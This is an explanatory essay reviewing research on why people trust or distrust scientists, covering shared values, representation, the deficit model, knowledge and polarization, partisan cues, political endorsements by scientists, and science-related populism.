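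People who thought scientists were neglecting health, energy or poverty trusted them less, as did those who thought scientists focused too much on weapons. This fits the shared-values account well. A person can consider weapons researchers brilliant and honest and still not want to rely on them if she opposes what they are working toward. But the direction of cause is uncertain here too, since people who already distrust scientists may assume they work on the wrong things.

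The pandemic surveys count against the idea that people trust scientists more when scientists seem to share their priorities. Seyd and colleagues asked people to place themselves and scientists on two scales, one between reducing infections and protecting the economy, and the other between reducing infections and protecting freedom. The distance between the two positions had no significant relationship with trust in scientists. People did trust politicians less if the politicians' positions seemed far from their own.

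One explanation is that people expect politicians to represent their wishes and scientists to report facts. If so, the parent can trust a virologist who wants stricter lockdowns than she does, as long as she believes his figures. Another is that the analysis controlled for party, fear of the virus and belief that scientists followed the rules. All of these may reflect values, so controlling for them may have hidden some of the effect of shared values. In the experiment, being in touch with "people like yourself" did raise trust in scientists. People may want scientists to care about them without needing scientists to agree with them on every policy.

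### Scientists who resemble the public

People may use a scientist's sex, race or background as a sign of whether she is on their side. *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA* (Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2025) examines this in groups that have trusted scientists less than other Americans for 50 years: women, Black people, rural residents, religious people, and people with less education or lower economic status. The researchers asked people whether they would trust advice from scientists similar to them in various ways, according to Northeastern University's *Trust in science is low among minorities for a reason*.

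Members of the less trusting groups put more trust in scientists who shared their characteristics. They also thought these scientists were more benevolent and, in most cases, had more integrity. Members of the more trusting groups were mostly indifferent to whether a scientist shared their characteristics. For example, David Lazer, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that women trust a scientist more if she is a woman, but that this makes no difference to men.

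The groups may differ because resemblance reassures people who have doubts. A white man from a city who already believes that scientists care about his interests wouldn't trust them more after learning that one of them looks like him. The University of Rochester's *When people see themselves in science, they trust it more* reports that people who saw scientists as unlike themselves were more likely to doubt that scientists are unbiased and that science benefits people like them. Those doubts were strongly related to trust.

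Groups that tend to trust scientists less are also underrepresented among them. According to Northeastern University, the scientific workforce is about 66% male and 92% from non-rural areas, compared with 50% and 80% of the population. Druckman and colleagues conclude that recruiting more scientists from these groups could raise trust. Their results make this plausible for individual encounters, such as a rural patient meeting a rural doctor, but it is less clear that recruitment would close the gaps in trust between groups. Women's share of scientific jobs in the United States has grown considerably since the 1970s, but the gap in trust between men and women has not narrowed.

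Representation also cannot be the only cause. Asian Americans trusted scientists highly regardless of representation. In the 68-country survey, women trusted scientists slightly more than men did, although women are a minority of scientists in most countries, and religious people trusted them slightly more than less religious people did. Past mistreatment by scientists gives some groups a more direct reason for distrust, one that doesn't depend on what scientists look like. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service observed almost 400 Black men with syphilis and left them untreated, even after penicillin became widely available.

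*Public perception of scientists*, an earlier experiment, found that a scientist's sex and race had little or no effect on how trustworthy people found her. This doesn't necessarily contradict Druckman and colleagues, because the result is an average across all respondents. If women trusted female scientists 6 points more than male scientists and men had no preference, the average effect would be only about 3 points, which is easy to miss. A scientist's politics mattered more. People found partisan scientists less trustworthy than politically independent ones, but partisanship had less effect on how competent they seemed. So people can judge competence separately from political loyalty to some extent, even if the *Nature* endorsement shows that one affects the other.

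### Do people take competence for granted?

Fiske's remark suggests that everyone knows scientists are competent, so trust in them depends on their motives. Several findings fit this account. Hardly anyone in the 68 countries called scientists unqualified. In *They never appear on TV*, researchers asked South Africans and Germans what makes a publicly visible scientist trustworthy, and several replied that they suspected scientists of hiding the truth for political reasons. Druckman and colleagues found that resemblance went with higher ratings of benevolence and usually integrity, both of which concern a scientist's character.

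But a quality can be very important without explaining why some people trust scientists more than others. The parent may never ask whether her pediatrician went to medical school, because she assumes he did, but she would leave at once if she found out he hadn't. Surveys can miss the importance of such a quality, because a belief that everyone holds cannot explain differences between people. Seyd and colleagues could detect it in their experiment because they described some scientists' work as poor, and competence then had the largest effect.

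People also differ in how much they take scientists' competence for granted. In the 68 countries, most people rated it highly, but their ratings of competence varied almost as much as their ratings of integrity (standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.78). Those who thought scientists had made bad predictions during the pandemic also trusted them less, which would be surprising if everyone took competence for granted.

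Gligorić and colleagues found that the link between competence and trust was much the same in all 45 occupations, but the link between morality and trust varied. It was strongest for scientists who work on contentious and polarized subjects, such as climatologists. A parent who hears that people are fighting over a vaccine may start to wonder whose side her pediatrician is on, but she would probably never wonder that about an astronomer.

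## Do people who know more science trust scientists more?

People who know more science trust scientists more on average, but the difference is small. Many scientists and officials expected a large difference, since they thought people distrusted science mainly because they knew little about it. Critics call this view the deficit model.

### The deficit model

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) recounts that in the 1980s scientists and governments worried that Europeans and North Americans were turning against science and that research budgets would suffer. In a 1985 report on the public understanding of science, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, argued that people who understood science better would make better decisions, and told scientists they had a duty to explain their work. In 1988 researchers in Britain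 and the United States developed a quiz of true-or-false statements, such as "all radioactivity is man-made." Surveys using quizzes like this one showed that the public knew little textbook science.

The deficit model is more plausible than its name suggests. Someone who believes the quiz statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes, while genetically modified ones do, has a reason to fear modified tomatoes. Learning that all tomatoes contain genes would remove that reason. Similarly, a parent who knows how researchers test vaccines has better grounds for trusting them than one who must assume they were tested. Defenders of the model need only claim that teaching people more science would bring their judgments much closer to those of experts, not that ignorance is the only cause of distrust.

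### How strong is the link?

Allum and colleagues reanalyzed 193 national surveys from 40 countries, conducted between 1989 and 2004. In each survey, they estimated how attitudes to science varied with science quiz scores among people of the same age, sex and education. On average, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz had attitudes that were 0.08 standard deviations more favorable. This difference was 0.14 when both the quiz and the attitudes concerned science in general.

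This relationship is weak. Someone who knows more science than 84% of the public is two standard deviations in knowledge above someone who knows more than just 16%, but we would expect their attitudes to differ by only 0.28 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the first person would be at about the 56th percentile in attitude and the second at about the 44th.

General science knowledge had almost no relationship with attitudes to genetically modified food. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted those attitudes better, as the tomato example would suggest, but its coefficient was still only about 0.07 when the published estimates were combined.

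Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, extended the work to 144 countries and about 149,000 people. People who knew more had more favorable attitudes in every country except Morocco, with a standardized coefficient of 0.158. However, the measure of knowledge was weak, because it combined whether people thought studying diseases was part of science, whether they had heard of vaccines, and how well they said they understood a definition of science that the interviewer had just read out.

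Both projects measured attitudes to science rather than trust in scientists. Cologna and colleagues measured trust in their 68-country survey but didn't quiz people on science, so the nearest comparison is with university education. The coefficient for university education was 0.035, which amounts to a gap of about 0.05 points on their 1-to-5 scale. In most countries, they found little or no credible evidence of a link. If we picked one person with a university education and one without at random, the first would be the more trusting about 52% of the time. The researchers could detect such a small difference only because they had so many respondents.

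A degree is a crude measure of scientific knowledge, since a law graduate may have given up science at 16. Sturgis and colleagues found no detectable link between university education and attitudes once they accounted for science knowledge and science classes. Poor quizzes can also make the link between knowledge and attitudes look weaker than it is. But people who already like science probably read more about it, so some of the link may come from attitudes affecting knowledge. Allum and colleagues did not try to explain what causes the link.

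### When knowledge widens disagreement

A weak average link can also hide differences between groups. In October 2025, Pew Research Center found that 56% of Democrats with a college degree had a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37% of Democrats without one. There was no similar gap among Republicans, few of whom had a great deal of confidence whether or not they had a degree.

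In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also gave them a science quiz and 14 mathematical word problems, and asked about their worldviews. "Hierarchical individualists" accept social ranks and dislike collective interference in individual decisions, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective attention to people's needs.

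People with higher scores were slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy, whereas the deficit model predicts that they would be more worried. Worldview mattered far more than either score. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4.

Kahan and colleagues found that people who knew more science were slightly more divided along cultural lines about climate change. This counts against the idea that people side with their group only because they cannot follow the evidence, since the best informed would then disagree least. Higher science scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap also widened with knowledge when the two groups rated the risks of nuclear power. But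 the correlations are tiny and the groups were already far apart, so the study is better evidence that knowledge fails to reduce disagreement than that it increases it.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six topics in the General Social Survey. Political and religious divisions over stem cells, the Big Bang and human evolution were generally larger among people with more education or scientific knowledge. For example, among people who had studied science in both high school and college, the odds of accepting the science on evolution fell by a further 24% with each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale. Political divisions over climate change also grew with scientific knowledge, but that analysis included only 141 people. Education did not widen divisions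 over nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which had not become part of America's political and religious conflicts.

Overall acceptance can be higher even where disagreement is wider. Suppose that among people without degrees, 60% of liberals and 50% of conservatives accept a finding, while among people with degrees, 90% of liberals and 55% of conservatives do. Acceptance is higher among graduates in both political groups, but the gap between the groups is also larger, at 35 points for graduates and 10 for non-graduates. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites research with a similar result, in which highly educated people were less likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change even though ideology divided them most.

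### Motivated reasoning or different starting points

Kahan and colleagues attributed the pattern to motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence so as to reach a conclusion that suits them. One person's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on it, but he could lose friends by holding the wrong one. If a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City worries aloud about warming, his coworkers might shun him. On this account, knowing more science makes him better at explaining away inconvenient evidence. Kahan and colleagues called this their best provisional explanation and wanted experiments to test it.

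Drummond and Fischhoff suggest other possibilities. Educated people may be more confident in their opinions, or may know better which side their party or church has taken. Earlier studies had found that disagreement also grows with how much people *think* they know, which skill at handling evidence does not easily explain.

Other critics argue that people with different prior beliefs can disagree about evidence without any motive to do so. Suppose two people hear a scientist say that humans are warming the planet. Both think there is a 70% chance that she is reliable, in which case she reports the truth. If she is unreliable, she is equally likely to say yes or no, whatever the truth is. If a listener's prior probability that humans are warming the planet is *p*, Bayes' rule gives

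probability that she is reliable = 0.7*p* / (0.7*p* + 0.15).

Neither listener wanted a particular answer, but they now disagree about whether the scientist is reliable. The one who began 90% sure of human-caused warming thinks there is an 81% chance that she is, while the one who began at 20% thinks there is a 48% chance. The doubter's belief in human-caused warming has risen from 20% to 59%, but he trusts the scientist less than before.

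Some evidence supports this account. *Reasoning about climate change* describes a study in which the link between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias disappeared once researchers controlled for prior beliefs. People who were more reflective relied more heavily on what they already believed. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, researchers expected Republicans and Democrats to misread numbers that went against their side, but found no such effect. They suspect the usual experiments don't separate the effect of prior beliefs from the effect of group loyalty.

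*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that people judged fictitious studies in line with their attitudes. More numerate people made less one-sided judgments, but the results did not settle whether numeracy changed how much people's attitudes influenced them. In *Contested science*, about 12% of participants held a more extreme version of their original belief after seeing evidence about climate change. People with better insight into how they interpreted evidence were less likely to react this way.

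The widening gaps on some American issues seem real, but it is much less certain that reasoning ability causes them. Different prior beliefs cannot fully explain them either, because people must have got those beliefs from somewhere, and party leaders are one possible source.

### People who overestimate what they know

People who think they already understand a subject have little reason to defer to an expert. In 2019 the cognitive scientist Philip Fernbach and his colleagues published surveys on genetically modified food from the United States, France and Germany. The strongest opponents of the food scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but rated their own understanding highest. The researchers found a similar pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change. In 2022 Nicholas Light, Fernbach and others reported the same pattern across a wider set of topics, including vaccination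 and nuclear power.

These findings make the deficit model harder to apply even when people lack knowledge. A parent who is sure she understands vaccines may see no point in reading a leaflet about them. But the studies do not show that overconfidence causes opposition. Strong opponents may have read a lot about the subject and learned things that are false.

In the 144-country analysis, people who said they knew more about science had more favorable attitudes toward it, partly because they did tend to know more. Overconfidence seems to be a problem among committed opponents of particular technologies rather than among confident people in general.

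### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The deficit model assumes that scientists have the relevant knowledge and the public lacks it. The British sociologist Brian Wynne described a case in which each side had part of it. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive cesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England, and the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Scientists expected the contamination to fall within weeks, but they were relying on how cesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it. In the hills' acidic, peaty soils, plants kept absorbing the cesium, and sheep kept eating the plants. The last restrictions in Cumbria lasted until 2012.

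The farmers knew the land and the animals, though nothing about cesium chemistry. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral treatment for the soil, farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition if penned. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also advised keeping sheep on the less contaminated valley grass, although farmers knew there was too little of it.

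These farmers' distrust rested on the scientists' track record, so a physics lesson would not have removed it. Unlike the parent judging a vaccine, they could see for themselves that a forecast had failed. But local knowledge could not replace science, because the farmers still needed someone with instruments to tell them whether their lambs were safe to eat.

### Knowledge for judging experts

Defenders of the deficit model can reply that quizzes test the wrong knowledge. Knowing how science works might help someone choose between two doctors, but knowing that the center of the earth is hot doesn't.

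*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* supports this with an experiment in which people read scientific claims that somebody disputed. On average, they believed a claim less if the person disputing it was an expert in the field or had no vested interest. But only participants with greater scientific literacy took account of the person's expertise and interests, which are among the kinds of evidence Goldman recommended. In *Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by “Survey Methods 101”*, researchers gave people a short lesson on polling. Afterwards, better-educated participants lowered their ratings of poor polls but not of good ones, though this seemed to be due more to their scientific literacy than to their schooling.

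In both cases knowledge seems to have made people more selective. If it leads people to trust good scientists more and bad ones less, their average trust may not change. The small coefficients are therefore evidence that knowledge does not make people much more trusting, but they do not show whether it makes people better at judging which scientists to trust.

Telling people that experts agree about the climate requires less teaching than explaining the science. In Hardwig's terms, it gives a layperson a reason to believe that the experts have good reasons for their view. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, researchers told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that only 63% did. They ran a similar test on genetically modified food, and on both subjects people's beliefs shifted with their estimates of the consensus.

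*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested consensus messages on more than 10,000 people. The standard message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, but changed their beliefs about climate change by only about a tenth of a standard deviation and did not directly increase support for public action. It worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less and on people on the political right, who had underestimated the agreement more. So the message did not widen disagreement, as science knowledge sometimes seems to. It would probably do little to persuade someone who thinks scientists agree only to protect their grants.

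## How do scientific questions become partisan?

A scientific claim becomes politicized when acceptance of it, or trust in the scientists who make it, comes to divide along party lines. Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether human activity is warming the planet, but not about how far away the moon is. Most of them know little about either subject, so ignorance cannot explain why only the first became partisan.

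### How the division spreads

The process usually starts with a finding that implies a policy. If burning coal and oil warms the planet, governments have a reason to tax or restrict them. Party leaders who dislike the policy can argue that it costs too much, or they can question the finding itself. Leaders on the other side then defend the finding. Journalists report what both sides say, and people who would never read a climate paper learn where their party stands.

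Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a signal from a party leader, commentator or institution from which followers learn what people like them think. A voter who cannot assess a climate model may reasonably follow a senator who shares her values, supposing that the senator has looked into the matter or employs people who have. She is deferring much as a parent defers to a pediatrician, although the senator's expertise is not in climate science.

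Distrust can then spread from the claim to the people who make it. By Bayes' rule, a listener who already doubts human-caused warming will trust a climate scientist less once she says it is happening. His party's leaders can therefore damage his trust in her by making him doubt the claim, even if they never attack her. He may extend that distrust to her colleagues and to subjects no politician has mentioned.

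### Fifty years of American surveys

The best-known evidence that Americans have divided over science comes from the General Social Survey. In *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere*, Gauchat (2012) analyzed 30,802 answers from 1974 to 2010 to the survey's question about confidence in the people who run the scientific community. He compared three predictions: that trust would rise in every group as society came to depend more on science, that it would fall in every group as people tired of experts and industrial risks, and that it would fall only among conservatives.

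The third prediction fitted best. Of the three ideological groups, conservatives were the most likely to have a great deal of confidence at the start and the least likely at the end. WGBH's *Study conservatives trust in science at record low* (2012) puts the conservative share at 48% in 1974 and 35% in 2010. Gauchat found no significant change among liberals or moderates after controlling for age, education, income and other characteristics.

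The data fitted a steady decline in conservatives' confidence in science better than the journalist Chris Mooney's account, in which they turned against science in two bursts, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and under George W. Bush. Conservatives with graduate degrees lost confidence too, so the decline did not come from conservatives becoming less educated.

The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how cultural values affect beliefs about risk, fairly objects that Gauchat's result depends on how many people chose the top answer to one part of one survey question. Over the whole period only 6.6% of respondents had "hardly any" confidence, so most conservatives who stopped choosing the top answer probably moved to "only some." Moderates had the lowest confidence for most of those years, yet they aren't usually described as hostile to science. The surveys are good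 evidence that conservatives became less enthusiastic about scientists, but much weaker evidence that they came to distrust them.

Trust in science changed differently by party than by ideology. Gauchat found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats over the whole period. In *The Strange New Politics of Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), Anthony Mills and Price St. Clair report that Republicans trusted science more than Democrats did until around 2000, and fell below them around 2008. Conservatives had been losing confidence for decades by then. The trends could differ because party and ideology overlapped less in the 1970s, when many conservatives were Democrats.

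The pandemic widened the partisan gap in confidence in scientists. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 65% in October 2025, while the share of Democrats went from 91% to 90%. All of the Republican decline had happened by December 2021, and confidence has barely changed since. Before the pandemic, White Americans had more confidence in scientists than Black Americans did. That racial gap largely closed because White Republicans lost confidence while Black Americans' views stayed much the same.

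Republicans doubt scientists' character more than their intelligence. Mills and St. Clair cite a 2024 Pew survey in which large majorities of both parties called scientists intelligent, but 52% of Republicans called them honest, compared with 80% of Democrats. Almost half of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought scientists disregard society's moral values.

Even so, most Republicans have confidence in scientists, and many Democrats seem unaware of this. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) found that Democrats think the gap in confidence between the parties is more than twice its real size.

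### Following leaders

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for these changes, each with different predictions. If people take cues from political leaders, opinion should shift when leaders change what they say, and people who follow the news closely should be the most divided. If distrustful groups moved from one party to the other, the gap between the parties should grow slowly, without much change in overall trust. If conservatives are reacting against regulation, they should doubt scientists whose findings justify it, but not scientists who develop products for industry.

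Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested the first explanation on climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They used software to measure changes in news coverage over the same years, including how often it carried cues from each party's politicians, and compared these changes with the trend in skepticism.

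Changes in skepticism about warming, including among Republicans, were related to cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula explain this as a backlash. Republicans who keep hearing Democrats demand action on warming come to see it as a Democratic cause and become more doubtful. If they are right, politicians can make a finding partisan by championing it, even if nobody on the other side has attacked it.

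However, Democrats presumably talk most about the climate when they are trying to pass a law about it, so the polls may partly reflect dislike of the law. To get better evidence of cause, Merkley and Stecula also tested party cues in an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited online. They concluded from the polls and the experiment together that cues from the opposing party change opinion.

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that, among conservatives, following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of doubt about climate change but had no influence on doubt about evolution, an older dispute. Comparisons over time and between countries, along with an experiment, also showed that public opinion on warming depended strongly on how common ideological cues were.

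His comparison fits Drummond and Fischhoff's suggestion that educated people are more divided because they know better which side their party has taken. But it also shows that elite cues cannot explain every divide, because conservatives who reject evolution evidently did not get the idea from political news, and many probably learned it in church.

Both studies concern belief in climate change, so they are weaker evidence about trust in scientists generally. The collapse in Republicans' confidence during the pandemic was fast enough to be explained by people following elite cues, but it could also be explained by people judging for themselves how experts had handled masks, tests and closures. Survey trends can't show which explanation is right.

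### Changing parties

Schulman and colleagues explain the reversal between the parties differently. For more than half a century, the same groups, including religious people and people without college degrees, have trusted scientists less than other Americans have. Over time, these groups moved toward the Republicans, while graduates and less religious people moved toward the Democrats. As a result, Republicans, who once trusted scientists more than Democrats did, now trust them less.

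A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that 50% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates have a great deal of trust in scientists, and that nobody ever changes their mind. In a party whose supporters are 60% graduates, the share with a great deal of trust is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%.

Suppose trust in scientists is 42% in a party where 60% of voters are graduates, and 38% in a party where 40% are. If the parties swap voters until those graduate shares are reversed, the second party will lead by four points instead. A pollster who looked only at party would report that one side had turned against science, even though no voter had changed their mind.

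The example also shows why changes in party membership cannot be the whole explanation. Even if one party had only graduates and the other had none, the gap could not exceed 20 points, and the gap in Pew's survey is 25. Sorting by religion and education at once could produce a bigger gap than either would alone, but not at the speed seen in the pandemic. For changing membership to explain the 22-point fall in Republican confidence, a party of constant size would have had to replace more than a fifth of its supporters in 20 months, even if everyone who left trusted scientists and everyone who joined did not. Trust also fell in the country as a whole over the same period, which sorting cannot explain.

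It also does not easily explain Gauchat's results. Conservatives' confidence still declined when he controlled for education and church attendance, the two characteristics that Schulman and colleagues consider most important to the change between the parties.

Mills and St. Clair suggest a variation that avoids some of these problems. Perhaps distrust itself now draws people to the right, whatever their education or religion. They point to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a critic of vaccines who was once on the left and became a leading figure in a Republican administration. Some of his admirers may have followed him without changing their opinion of scientists. On this view, people were already wary of powerful institutions when they changed parties. To test this, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly and see whether they lost trust before or after the change.

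### Disliking the remedy

The third explanation concerns scientists' work for governments. In the 1970s the United States set up agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which rely on scientists to decide what companies may emit or sell. The sociologist Sheila Jasanoff called this work regulatory science. Gauchat thought it could help explain the decline he found. Conservatives generally oppose regulation, and people increasingly saw science as a way to control risks rather than to produce more.

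The timing fits a gradual decline, and an experiment supports the basic idea. In a study reported in 2014 by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, people read the same forecast of rising temperatures with one of two proposed remedies. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was regulation, such as a tax on emissions, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. But readers can also infer from "regulation" and "free market" which party is likely to favor a proposal, so elite cues may explain part of the difference.

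Mills and St. Clair find that conservatives' trust in government rose and fell depending on which party held the White House, rather than declining along with their trust in science. Dislike of government is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they lost trust in science. Republicans have also become wary of science done for profit. In a 2023 survey, they distrusted industry research as much as Democrats did. Gallup found that the share of Republicans with a positive view of the pharmaceutical industry fell from 45% in 2020 to 13% in 2023, while the share of Democrats was 23% in both years.

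Americans on the right are wary of more than vaccines. When Edelman asked people in 2024 about green energy, artificial intelligence, gene-based medicine and genetically modified food, Americans on the right were 41 points more likely than those on the left to be hesitant or resistant. The regulation account may explain why Republicans turned on drug companies just as governments and employers were requiring people to take their vaccines, but it less easily explains this broader wariness. Some of these products depend on government support, but private companies sell all of them.

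In a 2025 study of 35 scientific professions, Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens found that conservatives trusted every one of them less than liberals did. Few of those professions have much to do with regulation, so opposition to particular rules cannot be the only cause. We would expect this result if distrust had already spread from a few disputed findings to scientists in general. The researchers also tested several short interventions meant to raise conservatives' trust, which barely helped.

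The three explanations are compatible and probably account for different parts of the history. A costly remedy gives leaders a reason to dispute a finding, and their cues can change opinion within months. Religious and less educated voters moved between the parties much more slowly, and their movement explains why Republicans, who once trusted scientists more than Democrats did, came to trust them less. None of the three explains well why conservatives' confidence fell so steadily from the 1970s on, though regulatory science probably comes closest.

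### When scientists take sides

The cues described so far came from politicians, but scientists can send them too, as *Nature* did when it endorsed Joe Biden. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang also measured how much this hurt trust in the journal. In the summer of 2021, he had half of a group of 4,260 Americans read about the endorsement and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

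Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower for being well informed, and 0.63 lower for being unbiased, than Trump supporters who read about the design. These are very large effects for a short message. Biden supporters' ratings rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the second increase was not statistically significant. The message did not noticeably change either group's opinion of the candidates, though the election had ended nine months earlier.

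Zhang then offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the coronavirus, at a time when the Delta variant was spreading. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the design asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with 22.9% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement did not significantly change Biden supporters' requests. Participants were making an actual choice, but passing over *Nature* was easy because they could get an article from the Mayo Clinic instead.

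Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who had been sure of it. This suggests that people learned something about the journal and revised their opinion of it, as a Bayesian would. If the message had merely put them in a partisan mood, it should have affected both groups about equally. Trust in scientists in general fell much less, and belief in human-caused climate change did not fall significantly. A single experiment cannot show how long the effects last, as Zhang notes in *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, a commentary on the results.

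People often trust an institution less when they see it as political, even if they share its politics. In *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*, Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023) asked 621 Americans how far political values influence the work of 40 institutions, from Congress to toll booth workers. Institutions seen as more political were trusted much less, with a correlation of −0.76 between their average ratings for politicization and trust. Among individual respondents the correlation was weaker, at −0.28 for a typical institution, because averaging removes the differences between people. The link was also weaker when people shared an institution's politics, but usually still negative.

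In one of their experiments, people read about an invented organization of park rangers and then voted on whether to give $100 to it or to one of two other groups. The table shows how many chose the rangers.

| What the rangers did | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed nobody | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Endorsed Trump | 54.1% | 12.6% |
| Endorsed Biden | 33.3% | 52.3% |

Even people who agreed with the rangers' choice became less willing to support them. Biden supporters did not react this way to *Nature*'s endorsement of him, perhaps because *Nature* criticized Trump's handling of the pandemic, a scientific subject, while rangers have no obvious reason to endorse anyone. Clark and colleagues also tried to make real organizations look less political, for example by having them promise to keep their members' values out of their work. These attempts mostly failed, much like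 the interventions in the study of 35 professions.

Individual scientists take sides far more often than journals do. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) analyzed the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics between 2016 and 2022 and found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users. One post in seven years was enough to count, but anyone who looks up a scientist online still has a fair chance of finding out her politics.

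They then showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented scientists, with political posts based on real ones. People rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. The penalties for moderate Republicans and Democrats were smaller, at 9% and 7%. The penalty for strong Republicans was so large because respondents from both parties applied it. Democratic respondents trusted Democratic scientists about as much as neutral ones, but trusted Republican scientists less. Republican respondents trusted strong partisans of either party less than neutral scientists, and trusted strong Democrats least.

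Scientists may not need to avoid politics altogether to keep people's trust, because supporting a policy is different from supporting a candidate. Alabrese and colleagues cite a 2017 study by John Kotcher and others in which climate scientists who argued for a policy lost almost no credibility, unless the policy was building nuclear power plants. Staying silent also gives only partial protection, because scientists can lose trust just by reporting findings that people already associate with one side. In a further experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, Republicans found economists less credible if the economists had merely shared research that went against Republican views.

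### Countries where the divide is missing or reversed

Most of this research is American, and its results do not hold everywhere. In the 68-country survey, Cologna and colleagues asked people to place themselves on a left-right scale and a liberal-conservative scale. In 41 countries they found no credible evidence that trust in scientists was related to left-right position, and in 48 they found none that it was related to liberal-conservative position. Right-leaning or conservative people trusted scientists less in several European and North American countries, but right-leaning people trusted them more in some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa.

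Some of the national samples were too small to detect a weak link, so politics may still matter in countries where none was found. The results also depend on which political labels a survey uses. Even in the United States, people who called themselves liberal trusted scientists more, but those who placed themselves on the left did not, so a survey that asked only about left and right would have missed the country's best-known divide over science.

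The reversals are harder to dismiss. If conservatism itself made people distrust science, it should do so in most places. Cologna and colleagues suggest that political leaders' attitudes matter more than people's own ideology, because right-wing parties have encouraged doubts about scientists in some countries and left-wing parties in others. This favors elite cues, although they offer it only as a possible explanation. To test it, researchers would have to compare what each country's politicians say about scientists with what their voters believe.

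American history suggests that either the left or the right can turn against scientists. According to Mills and St. Clair, many people in the 1960s and 1970s identified science with the military and the companies that supplied it, and the backlash came mostly from the left.

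## Why do some people reject scientific authority altogether?

Some people think ordinary people's common sense is a better guide than academic research, and that academics have no right to overrule it. Researchers call this view science-related populism. It goes further than partisan doubt, since a voter who doubts climate scientists because his party does may still think trained researchers are the right people to study the climate. Science-related populism is one explanation for broad distrust of scientists, along with a preference for hierarchy, exclusion from scientific institutions, and past mistreatment.

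### Common sense against the academic elite

In *Science-related populism*, Mede and Schäfer (2020) define this populism as a set of ideas about a moral conflict between ordinary people and an academic elite of universities, institutes and experts. Populists regard ordinary people as virtuous and united by shared values and common sense, and the elite as selfish, biased or corrupt. They believe this elite has taken two kinds of authority that belong to the people.

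Decision-making sovereignty is the right to decide what scientists study, how they study it and who gets research funding. Mede and Schäfer give the example of Jair Bolsonaro. As president of Brazil, he said that research must "generate immediate return to the taxpayer" shortly before his government announced cuts to public universities.

Truth-speaking sovereignty is the right to say what counts as true. Mede and Schäfer cite a study of a Canadian radio talk show that presented firsthand experience as more reliable than academic studies and strong feeling as a sign that an opinion was sound. A parent who thinks this way might give more weight to a fever in her cousin's child than to a vaccine trial, because she knows the child.

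A thoroughgoing science-related populist wants common sense to replace expertise. Much criticism of science is not populist by Mede and Schäfer's definition, including ethical worries about biotechnology, religious objections, and studies that companies commission to dispute findings about smoking. Even people who think scientists are corrupt may have nothing against science itself. On two Finnish right-wing websites, writers and readers generally accepted scientific methods but thought that academics misapplied them for ideological reasons. They wanted better experts, as do many conspiracy theorists.

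Rejecting scientific authority altogether is probably rare. In the 68-country survey by Cologna and colleagues, 75% of people agreed that scientific methods are the best way to find out whether something is true.

### How it differs from political populism

Political populism also sets a virtuous people against an elite, but the quarrel is about who governs.

| | Political populism | Science-related populism |
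|---|---|---|
| The people | Citizens with a common will | Ordinary people with shared common sense |
| The elite | Mainly politicians | Universities, research institutes and experts |
| What the people should control | Political decisions | What scientists study, and what counts as true |

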